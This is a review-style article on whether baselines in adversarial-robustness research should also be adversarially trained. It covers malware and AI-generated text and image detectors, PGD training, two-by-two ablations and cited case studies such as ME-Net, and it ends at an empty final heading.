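# Adversarially trained baselines and fair comparison in robustness research

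## Adversarial training and how robustness comparisons are made

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a machine-learning model with altered inputs during training and adjusts it until it classifies most of them correctly. This is one of the main defences against evasion attacks, in which somebody alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, such as a malicious program changed to get past a virus scanner or a machine-written essay changed to pass as a student's own. Researchers who propose some other defence usually compare its results with those of a few baseline models. They disagree about whether the baselines should also be adversarially trained, and the choice can greatly affect the size of the reported improvement.

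Suppose a group builds a malware detector with a new architecture and compares it with three older detectors. Only the new detector's training data includes attacked files. An attack gets nearly every malicious file past the older three and very few past the new one. The group credits the architecture, but nobody knows how the older detectors would have done with the same training.

Training alone can produce a gap of that size. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained the same network architecture in six ways. Its input listed which Windows API calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) appeared in a file. After ordinary training, a gradient-based attack named rFGSM got 99.7% of the malicious test files past the network. After training on files altered by that attack, it got 5.9% past.

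The improvement was narrower than it appears from those two numbers. An attack from an earlier study, not used in this training, still succeeded with 35.0% of the files, and the hardened network flagged 11.8% of harmless programs, up from 8.2% before. Even so, anyone who had trained a new architecture this way and compared it with the ordinary network could have reported a drop of 60 or 90 points that came entirely from the training.

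### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Attackers' goals differ by field. In image classification, any wrong label may count as a success, while a malware author only wants malicious files to be classified as benign. Defence research mostly assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence itself, because a defence that works only while it stays secret is of little use. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and may be limited to a certain number of queries.

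Threat models usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that they allow. For images, the budget often limits how much any single pixel may change. That measure is of little use when every feature is zero or one, so Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, count how many features of an Android app the attack flips. For text, *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version.

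Attacks are not always limited to small changes, though. Malware must still work after it is changed, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the attack add API calls but never remove any. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, distinguish problem-space attacks from feature-space attacks for a related reason. A problem-space attack edits the program itself, while a feature-space attack edits the list of numbers that goes into the model and may end at a list that no working program could produce.

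With a budget in place, robustness has a definition. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss as follows (with $d$ here for the distance between two inputs):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

For each input $x$ with true label $y$, the expression takes the highest loss $L$ that the model $f$ incurs on any altered version $x'$ within the budget $\epsilon$, then averages these losses over the data. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. Researchers can seldom compute the maximum exactly, so they run an attack and use the highest loss it finds. The attack may miss a worse input, so robustness measured this way is an upper limit on the true robustness, and a weak attack makes any defence look good.

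This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. This standard is hard to meet. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. Running the same attack on every model can therefore make a comparison unfair. The attack's settings come from work on older models, and it may fail on the new defence only because nobody adjusted it.

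### Training against the attack

The form of adversarial training on which most later work builds comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They put the worst-case loss inside the training problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

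Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta_i$ for the change to the input $x_i$ and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes within the budget. The attacker picks each $\delta_i$ to push the loss up. The developer picks $\theta$ to bring it down, and has to reckon with the attacker's best move on every input. In practice the training runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and shift each one to a random point within its budget.
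2. Run the inner attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows in which direction each pixel would have to change for the loss to rise. Take a small step of size $\alpha$ that way. If the step has left the permitted region, move back to the nearest permitted point. In symbols, $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the move back. Repeat this a fixed number of times. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)
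3. Keep the true labels, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent so that the loss on the attacked inputs falls.
4. Go on to the next batch. When an example comes round again, attack it afresh, from a new random start, against the weights as they now stand.

The weight update treats the gradient at the attacked input as the gradient of the worst-case objective. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for typical neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their observation that the loss fell steadily in experiments.

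"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The training attack took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

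Two failures in those 2017 experiments matter for training a baseline this way. Networks trained at a large budget against a one-step attack overfitted to the narrow set of changes that attack produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD learned to give every input the same label, although ordinary training worked for the same networks.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted the adversarial training loop to malware. Each batch held 16 files, and the inner attack altered only the malicious ones, since people who write harmless software have no reason to disguise it. The rFGSM version of the attack took 50 small steps that allowed fractional feature values, then rounded each feature to zero or one using a random threshold and restored any API call that the original file contained.

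Some papers use the name adversarial training for a simpler procedure that attacks a trained model once, adds the altered samples to the training set, and trains the model again. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) calls this adversarial retraining and distinguishes it from adversarial training, which uses a continuous supply of new attacked examples. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for attacks and defences, also uses the name adversarial training for a routine that enlarges the training set statically.

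The distinction matters because the fixed samples exploit weaknesses of the earlier model. After retraining fixes those weaknesses, an attacker can search the new model for others, which the training did not prepare it to resist. A baseline retrained once on fixed samples is therefore probably less robust than readers would expect from the label "adversarially trained". Bostani and colleagues identify many earlier malware studies that relied on retraining.

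There are practical reasons for that. Retraining works with older learning algorithms as well as neural networks, and adversarial training needs eight to ten times the computation of ordinary training, according to an estimate that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite. Attacks limited to what a real app can contain take far more computation. Bostani and colleagues estimate that training a neural network with one of these attacks takes around 15 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data).

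### Accuracy, attack success and the threshold

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. When researchers run several attacks, an input should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs, usually ones the model first classified correctly, on which the attack works.

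Comparing malware or AI-text detectors also requires choosing a threshold, the score above which an input counts as malicious or machine-written. In *RAID*, a benchmark for AI-text detectors, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human-written texts, then reported how much machine-written text it caught. They did this because false accusations do harm. The results depended heavily on the false-positive rate chosen, and one commercial detector, ZeroGPT, could not get below 16.9%. The 2026 study of contaminated text still uses the 5% convention.

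In an invented example, a test set holds 200 harmless and 100 malicious files. The developer sets the threshold so that 10 of the harmless files score above it, and the detector then flags 90 of the malicious ones. An attacker alters those 90 files within the budget, and 63 of them evade detection.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Clean accuracy | (190 + 90) / 300 | 93.3% |
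| Attack success rate | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| Robust accuracy, malicious files only | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| Robust accuracy, all files | (190 + 27) / 300 | 72.3% |

The figures of 27% and 72.3% describe the same attack on the same detector and differ only in whether the count includes the harmless files, which nobody attacked. Lowering the threshold can also make a detector look more robust. If it is lowered until 40 harmless files score above it, fewer of the altered files are likely to get through, even though the model hasn't changed. The hardened network of Al-Dujaili and colleagues had a false-positive rate 3.6 points above that of the ordinary one, which may account for a little of its ninety-point gain, but hardly all of it.

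An attack success rate also means little without the attack's perturbation budget. Against PAD-SMA, an Android malware defence, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report a success rate of 36.34% with fewer than ten changed features, 89.79% with up to fifty, and 94.56% with no limit. In earlier tests against fifteen weaker gradient-based attacks, also with no limit, PAD-SMA's accuracy had stayed above 83.45%.

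### Two kinds of detector

The word "detector" has two meanings in this literature, and some systems include both kinds. A malware or AI-text detector flags inputs that are unwanted in themselves. An adversarial-example detector protects another model by flagging inputs that someone has altered to mislead that model.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write the malware detector as $f$ and the adversarial-example detector as $g$. If the score from $g$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the system keeps the label from $f$. If the score is above $\tau$, the system treats the file as malicious when $f$ labels it malicious, and when $f$ labels it benign, the system either holds it for inspection or treats it as malicious to be safe.

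An attacker who does not know about $g$ tries only to get a benign label from $f$. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call such an attack oblivious. An adaptive attacker must both get the benign label and keep the score from $g$ within $\tau$. This is harder, but it is the attack that detectors should be judged against. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) surveyed ten proposed detectors and found that many missed adversarial examples even under oblivious attacks.

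Adversarial training applies to a malware classifier in an obvious way, but it is less clear which adversarially trained model $g$ should be compared with. It could be a hardened $g$, or a hardened $f$ used without $g$.

### Where researchers differ

One position is that every baseline should get the same adversarial training as the new defence, because otherwise it is unclear how much of the difference in robustness comes from the new idea. Tramèr and colleagues found that many papers claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. This supports the position, because comparing the combinations only with undefended baselines, trained on unattacked inputs, could not have revealed the problem.

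Other researchers leave baselines as they are, sometimes for good reason. Dugan and colleagues tested twelve AI-text detectors without retraining any, because they wanted to know how off-the-shelf detectors cope with unfamiliar text. Four of the twelve were commercial services whose models outsiders cannot access, and several others compute a statistic from an existing language model's output probabilities, which leaves little to train. Undefended models are also useful for comparison with hardened ones. Bostani and colleagues measure the benefit of adversarial training by subtracting the ordinary model's robust accuracy from that of the adversarially trained model.

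People who agree that baselines need adversarial training can still disagree about whether a given baseline had enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model may overfit to the attack used in its training, in which case testing with that attack overstates its robustness. But a baseline trained against a weak attack does badly under a proper test, which makes the new defence look better than it should.

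The right baseline for adversarial-example detectors is an open question. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier takes too much computation to use. This suggests comparing such a detector with adversarially trained classifiers at $\epsilon/2$, as well as with other detectors.

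## The case for adversarially training every baseline

Many proposed defences combine a new idea with adversarial training, which can add tens of percentage points of robust accuracy on its own. A paper that credits its idea with the gain over an undefended baseline should therefore also report results for the same model with adversarial training alone.

Adversarially training every baseline is ordinary ablation, applied to the component that probably matters most. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues already recommend attacking versions of a defence with some components removed, and ask anyone who combines several techniques to explain why the combination is useful.

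The argument also applies to older systems in the same results table. Suppose a paper claims that its architecture resists attacks better than three earlier ones. Each of the three might have gained more from adversarial training than the new architecture did, so all three need that training before the comparison can support the claim. This is not always possible, because some detectors have nothing to train. If the paper claims only that an added component makes one architecture more robust, the only baseline it needs is that architecture without the component, adversarially trained.

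### Four models instead of two

The way to separate the two effects is to build four versions of the same model. Write $Y(m,t)$ for robust accuracy in percent, where $m$ is 1 if the model includes the proposed method and 0 if it does not, and $t$ is 1 if the model had adversarial training and 0 if it did not. All four versions have to face the same threat model and perturbation budget, each under the strongest attack that anyone can find for it. The figures here are invented:

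| | No adversarial training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the method | $Y(0,0)=5$ | $Y(0,1)=48$ |
| With the method | $Y(1,0)=12$ | $Y(1,1)=50$ |

A paper that compares its finished defence with an undefended baseline reports $Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)$, a gain of 45 points. Subtracting $Y(0,1)$ and adding it back splits that gain in two:

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)]}_{48-5\,=\,43}+\underbrace{[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)]}_{50-48\,=\,2}$$

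Adversarial training alone gives 43 of the 45 points, and the method adds 2.

The same gain also splits another way, through $Y(1,0)$:

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)]}_{12-5\,=\,7}+\underbrace{[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)]}_{50-12\,=\,38}$$

Now the method gets credit for 7 points instead of 2. The two answers differ because the method helps an ordinary model more than it helps an adversarially trained one. Statisticians call this difference the interaction:

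$$[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)]-[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)]=2-7=-5$$

The method's 7 points, the training's 43 and the interaction of −5 add up to the 45. A negative interaction suggests that the method and the training partly fix the same weaknesses. If the interaction is positive, a method could be nearly useless alone and still be worth adding to an adversarially trained model.

Both splits are equally valid algebraically. The first is usually more relevant because adversarial training is already available to anyone, so a developer wants to know what the new method would add to it. If the method were established and adversarial training were new, the second split would be the natural choice.

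Now suppose that $Y(0,1)$ is 53 and the other three figures stay the same. The reported gain would still be 45 points. But adversarial training alone would now give a gain of 48 points, adding the method to it would lose 3, and the interaction would be −10. A developer would do better to use adversarial training without the method, and comparing $Y(1,1)$ with $Y(0,0)$ would not show this.

The result is also harder to establish when the baseline is adversarially trained. Sampling error hardly matters for a difference of 45 points, but with 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. It helps to test both models on the same inputs and to repeat the training. The estimate also depends on how well the baseline was tuned.

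### Where the robustness of ME-Net came from

ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020, is a real example of this. It randomly discards a large share of an image's pixels, estimates the missing values from those that remain, and passes the reconstructed image to a classifier trained on images reconstructed in the same way. ME-Net has two versions, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training.

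ME-Net's reconstruction step has no usable gradient, so the attack in the original evaluation computed gradients as if reconstruction returned the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy to 35% for the ordinarily trained version and 50% for the adversarially trained one, in line with the original results. But the attack did not account for the random choice of pixels at each step. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random choices, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%.

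The same network architecture with adversarial training and no ME-Net reaches over 40%. So ME-Net appeared to improve adversarial training by up to ten points under the first attack, but made it more than eight points worse under the better attack. Every comparison in the two-by-two table depends on the quality of the attacks, and the one that isolates the method's effect is especially sensitive to it because it is a difference between two large numbers.

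The eight-point loss doesn't prove that discarding pixels is harmful. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in ME-Net's adversarial training was probably too weak to find the worst inputs. The combination might have done better with a stronger attack in the training loop, but nobody tried it. For one variant of ME-Net, they estimated that adversarial training would take around ten years of processor time.

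They discovered the source of the other version's robustness partly by accident. While looking for bugs in their own attack, they removed the pre-processing and attacked the classifier by itself. They expected its accuracy to collapse, as it does for networks with ordinary training, but they could not push it below 10%. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who can steer a model away from the right answer normally gets its accuracy close to zero. The classifier's gradients were also easy to interpret, as other researchers had observed with adversarially trained models.

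So perhaps two thirds of the 15% came from the classifier's training images, and the rest from reconstructing incoming images at test time. That division is rough, since a better attack on the bare classifier might still lower its accuracy below 10%. The result also gives some support to the prediction in the ME-Net paper that training on masked images would produce more robust features. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that when a defence trains a classifier along with other components, an ablation can show which of them provides the robustness.

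An adversarially trained baseline isn't enough for a fair comparison if the attack on the new defence is poor. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen, blends each incoming image with several others and averages the network's outputs. Its strongest version uses a network trained with a form of adversarial training. That network alone keeps 42.5% accuracy under attack. The original paper reported roughly 57% with the blending added, even under an attack meant to be adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack and got 43.9%, which cut the gain over the baseline from more than 14 points to 1.4.

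### How often papers leave the comparison out

The most direct statement of the rule comes from software engineering. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examines papers on methods that test a network by searching for inputs it gets wrong, which developers can then use to train the network further and repair it. The paper lists ten hazards in how researchers evaluate such methods, and the tenth, H10, is "No adversarial training". Ghamizi and colleagues write that "a fair evaluation would require comparing any approach to basic Madry adversarial training." To rate an evaluation as adequate, they also expect it to test how the approach interacts with adversarial training, which amounts to filling in all four cells, and to try more advanced variants of the training.

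They collected 86 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 30 published in leading software-engineering venues. H10 did not apply to 22 of them, because 21 did not aim at robustness and one came out before anyone had demonstrated that adversarial training works. None of the remaining eight tested what adversarial training would have achieved.

The count of eight is small and may still be too high. A breakdown elsewhere in the same study lists only five of the 30 papers as improving robustness and four as improving accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the eight seem to include some that never claimed robustness. The sample also ends in 2022 and covers one research community, so it can't show whether practice has improved since or how common the omission is among papers that propose defences.

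Ghamizi and colleagues treat the lack of robust models to start from as a separate hazard. Here they also count 22 papers, all of which tested only non-robust models, and two more that used weakly hardened models. They object because a method can improve a non-robust model more than a robust one. In the invented table, the non-robust model gains 7 points and the robust one gains 2.

Their own experiment fills in all four cells for several methods. It starts from a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and trains it further, either on unattacked images or on those images together with PGD-attacked versions. In some runs, a testing metric picks part of the training images. Neuron coverage measures how many of the network's units a set of images activates, surprise adequacy measures how unusual the network's internal activity is, and DeepGini uses the output probabilities. Robust accuracy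 here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8 on the 255-point pixel scale:

| How the extra training chose its images | Ordinary further training | Adversarial further training |
|---|---|---|
| No metric | 2.2% | 36.6% |
| Neuron coverage | 1.4% | 23.8% |
| Surprise adequacy | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepGini | 1.5% | 20.1% |

A researcher who combined neuron coverage with adversarial training could report a gain of 21.6 points over ordinary further training. Adversarial training alone gains 34.4 points, so adding neuron coverage reduces the gain by 12.8 points. The sign reverses as it did in the invented example, but here the data are real and the effect is larger. The other two metrics do worse. With a fourth metric, first-order loss, the network did no better than guessing, even on unaltered images.

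Part of that loss may come from the choice of data. The runs with a metric used half of the original training images and a selected tenth of the other half, while the ordinary run without a metric used the full set. Ghamizi and colleagues say they kept the amount of different data equal across runs by altering images at random, but using fewer original images could still have worsened the results of the runs with a metric.

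Testing with a weak attack would have hidden most of the harm. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, adversarial training scored 68.9% without a metric and 67.9% with neuron coverage, so the metric appears to lower the score by one point instead of nearly thirteen.

Ghamizi and colleagues write that adversarial training always gave the best improvement in robustness. Their results contain two exceptions under AutoAttack, both among the five networks that were already robust. DeepGini reached 66.2% on one of these, against 64.8% for adversarial training without a metric, and surprise adequacy reached 63.9% on another, against 62.2%. With 1,000 test images, gaps that small may be due to chance. Both results are within half a point of what the same networks scored before any further training. Further adversarial training lowered the robust accuracy of four of the five robust networks, in one case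 from 66.6% to 54.5%. For those four, the fair baseline for a repair method is the network before further training.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn about baselines more broadly in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. One of the ten pitfalls they describe is the "inappropriate baseline", an evaluation with no baseline methods, or too few, which makes it impossible to demonstrate an improvement on the state of the art. They advise researchers to include simple models, consider software that automatically selects and tunes standard models, and check whether a method without machine learning would do the job.

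Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for machine learning pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, chosen to cover a range of topics. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. A pitfall counted as "present" if it affected the experiments throughout and the paper did not remedy it, and as "partly present" if the paper had dealt with some of its effect. The updated version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), reports that an inappropriate baseline was present in six of the 30 papers (20%).

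That figure doesn't estimate how many security papers leave their baselines without adversarial training. The description of the pitfall doesn't mention adversarial training, and a paper with a dozen undefended baselines could still avoid the pitfall.

Even when no attacker is involved, a missing baseline can also lead researchers to credit a complicated idea for results that a simpler method can match. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, reads the code as a sequence, and one might credit its results to that ability. Arp and colleagues compared it with a linear classifier that only registers which short runs of symbols occur. At the same false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of the flawed snippets, while VulDeePecker, with about eighteen times as many parameters, caught 81.8%.

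Arp and colleagues warn that a comparison with mostly identical learning models gives too little context, which seems to count against the two-by-two design because its models are all nearly identical. Their similarity helps identify the cause of a gain. To test whether the finished system is better than what people already use, a paper also needs dissimilar competitors. Both the near-identical models and the competitors need adversarial training if the paper claims that its idea makes a model harder to attack.

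### Methods that use no adversarial training

The argument so far assumes that the proposed defence includes adversarial training. If it doesn't, comparing $Y(1,0)$ with $Y(0,0)$ is already a fair way to identify the cause of the difference. Neither model was adversarially trained, so the 7-point difference in the invented table is due to the method, and an adversarially trained baseline would add nothing to that finding.

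Ghamizi and colleagues still ask for the comparison with adversarial training for "any approach", and there is a good reason for it, though a different one. Anyone choosing a defence needs to know that the method reaches 12% and adversarial training reaches 48%. A paper that recommends its method as a defence should therefore report $Y(0,1)$ as a competitor. It should preferably report $Y(1,1)$ too, because a method that loses to adversarial training may still add robustness when combined with it.

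A method can be less robust than an adversarially trained baseline and still be useful. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and can lower clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues observe that where attacks are very unlikely and errors on attacked inputs do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. There, a method with 12% robust accuracy and no other drawbacks could be the better choice. They also write that the purpose of research should shape its evaluation, and a study of why some architectures resist attacks slightly better than others does not need to beat adversarial training.

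However, a method without adversarial training may still change the training in other ways, and the baseline then needs those changes too. The version of ME-Net without adversarial training learned from several masked copies of each image. The repair methods that Ghamizi and colleagues tested give a network 40 extra passes through its training data. After repair guided by neuron coverage, with no adversarial training, the network's accuracy on images with common distortions such as altered brightness rose from 57.5% to 62.9%. Continuing ordinary training for the same 40 passes brought it to 70.4%, so the smaller gain after repair is not evidence that neuron coverage helped.

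## The case for baselines left as they are

An adversarially trained baseline helps show where a gain in robustness came from, but some studies have other aims. Researchers need models without adversarial training to test the detectors that companies sell today, or to measure how much clean accuracy a model loses when it is made robust.

Few researchers argue explicitly for undefended baselines. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) argues for them as a way to measure what is lost by defending a model, and *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial training fails for one kind of detector. Neither paper argues for leaving out adversarially trained models. Readers have to infer the other reasons from practice, because researchers often put existing detectors in their tables unchanged without saying why.

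### Testing detectors that people already use

Someone who relies on a detector wants to know whether an attacker can evade it in its current form. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) examined this for image detectors in *RAID: A Dataset for Testing the Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors*, which is separate from the RAID benchmark for AI-text detectors.

The study started with seven published detectors. Several did poorly on the new test images even without an attack, so the researchers retrained four of them, using ordinary training on 2.3 million real and 9.2 million generated images from the D³ dataset, all unattacked. The other three kept their published weights.

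The benchmark measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the paper's first version, retraining raised the AUROC of one detector, CNNSpot, from 0.46 to 0.99 on unattacked images.

The attack runs PGD for ten steps against several detectors at once, changing the pixels to raise the average loss of the group. To imitate an attacker with no access to the target, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six detectors and tested the altered images on the seventh. They also attacked each detector directly. A revised version of the paper gives these results:

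| Detector | Weights | AUROC, direct attack (budget 8/255) | AUROC, attack on the other six (16/255) | Fall from unattacked AUROC, attack on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | retrained | 0.00 | 0.33 | 66.2% |
| Corvi and colleagues' detector | retrained | 0.00 | 0.16 | 83.8% |
| UnivFD | retrained | 0.00 | 0.16 | 82.5% |
| LaDeDa | retrained | 0.00 | 0.35 | 56.1% |
| RINE | published | 0.03 | 0.06 | 92.7% |
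| DRCT, ConvNeXt version | published | 0.01 | 0.24 | 72.9% |
| DRCT, CLIP version | published | 0.00 | 0.02 | 96.8% |

The attack altered both real and generated images, which is how AUROC can fall below 0.5, where the detector usually gives the real image the higher score. The first version of the paper reported that the attack lowered AUROC less on the other six, to between 0.43 and 0.67. In a control test, random noise of the same maximum size lowered AUROC by at most 15.9%.

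Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images. Sightengine detected 66% of them before the attack and none afterwards, while HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%.

They argue that a detector which fails on their dataset will almost certainly be vulnerable to more realistic attackers. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a determined attacker would tailor the attack to the target. LaDeDa had the highest AUROC when the attack used the other six detectors, but a direct attack with half the budget reduced its AUROC to zero.

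None of the seven detectors was adversarially trained. The benchmark shows that these versions are easy to fool, but not how robust the same architectures could become. The benchmark alone would also be a poor test of a new, adversarially trained detector, because Eddoubi and colleagues made the images to fool detectors with ordinary training. A hardened detector might resist those images and still fail against an attack designed for it.

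The retraining also makes the study less of a test of detectors as people use them, because only the three unchanged detectors and the small commercial test cover tools that people could already have been using. Retraining was still sensible, since attacking a detector that already fails on ordinary images shows little.

### Detectors with nothing to train

Some detectors cannot be trained on attacked examples because they have no training stage. One is the detector introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). It divides how unlikely a text is under one language model by how unlikely that model's next-word predictions are under a second model, and flags the text as machine-written if the ratio is low. The division corrects for unusual prompts, which can make even machine-written text unlikely, as *DACTYL* (2025) explains with the example of a capybara that is an astrophysicist.

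Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text under a language model with the probabilities of alternative wordings sampled from a model. Machine-written text tends to be more probable than the alternatives, while human text tends to be about as probable.

*Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) and *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) both compare their own trained detectors with these two as they are. Even when a baseline is left as it is, someone has to choose its language models and threshold. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used the pair of models that the inventors of Binoculars had found best, and set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate.

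A poor choice of threshold can make such a baseline look useless. In one of Sandhan and colleagues' tests, Fast-DetectGPT caught 2% of machine-written texts with a false-positive rate of 0.35%, while Binoculars caught 79.65% with a false-positive rate of 10.87%. Jiang and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 5% and found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 24.9% and Binoculars 37.1% on a different sample from the same collection. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the thresholds probably account for much of the gap in the first test.

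These detectors do have parameters, because the language models inside them have billions. Jiang and colleagues also tested ImBD, which fine-tunes Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model to favour machine-written style. On a benchmark called EvoBench, ImBD reached an average AUROC of 0.929, against 0.736 for Fast-DetectGPT. ImBD's training is not adversarial, but a researcher could try adding attacked texts to it. The result would be a different detector that needs labelled examples, so a paper should report it as an extra baseline and not as Fast-DetectGPT itself.

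Detectors without a trained classifier are also vulnerable to attack. Some image detectors pass each image through an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds images. They flag images it rebuilds with little error, because the autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than real ones. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that attackers can fool these detectors.

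Suppose a paper compares a new, adversarially trained text classifier with Binoculars, and the classifier resists attacks better. The comparison is useful to anyone choosing between the two, but the whole gain could come from the adversarial training. Adding a standard classifier with the same training would test that, and Binoculars could stay in the table unchanged.

### When adversarial training costs too much or backfires

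Adversarial training takes longer mainly because of the inner attack, in which each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Retraining a detector for the image benchmark took up to 18 hours on four A100 GPUs. With a ten-step attack in the training loop, the same run could take up to 198 hours, or just over eight days. Ten baselines with three runs each could take around eight months on the same GPUs.

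This explains why papers leave the comparison out, but it doesn't make their claims better supported. Researchers who adversarially trained their own method can usually do the same for the network without that method, which takes about as much compute or less. They can then adversarially train the one or two strongest competitors and make no claim about why the new system beats the rest.

Limited computing power is a better reason to leave baselines as they are when a new method is meant to avoid adversarial training. Researchers proposing such a method may be unable to adversarially train any model. They can still quote published results for an adversarially trained model, if the threat model and data match, so that readers can see how much robustness the new method gives up to save computation.

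Adversarial training can also make a baseline much less accurate on unaltered inputs. Zhang and colleagues applied three forms of it to four detectors of AI-generated images, including CNNSpot and UnivFD. With ordinary training, CNNSpot classified 99.9% of unaltered images correctly on one dataset, and none under AutoAttack. After training against PGD, it scored 50.6% on unaltered images and 44.2% under AutoAttack.

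The 44.2% is worthless despite the apparent gain in robustness, because with two equally sized classes, a detector that called every image real would score 50% with or without an attack. UnivFD failed differently. After training with TRADES, which penalises a model for changing its predictions under attack, it kept 95.5% clean accuracy but scored only 0.06% under AutoAttack.

The problem seems specific to the task. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained a standard network to tell cats from dogs, it did not collapse. They estimated how much information the network's internal features contained about the correct labels of generated images, and the estimate stayed near zero throughout adversarial training.

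However, Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, so they had less reason to search for settings that would make adversarial training work. In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, small networks also collapsed to a single label, while larger ones learned. The failures on image detectors are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that no form of adversarial training would work on them.

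One of the comparisons also shows that a hardened baseline can have the wrong training for the test. It used versions of UnivFD whose image encoders had been hardened for general use against pixel changes of up to 2 or 4 on the 255-point scale, while the test allowed changes of up to 8. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was about 2% on one dataset and 8% on the other, but these results are weak evidence of what training against changes of up to 8 could achieve.

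Results like these are a good reason to report the undefended model as well as the hardened one. Readers who see clean and robust accuracy for both can recognise when the hardened one has collapsed. If a paper reports only the hardened model, a broken baseline can make the new defence look better than it is.

### Measuring what robustness costs

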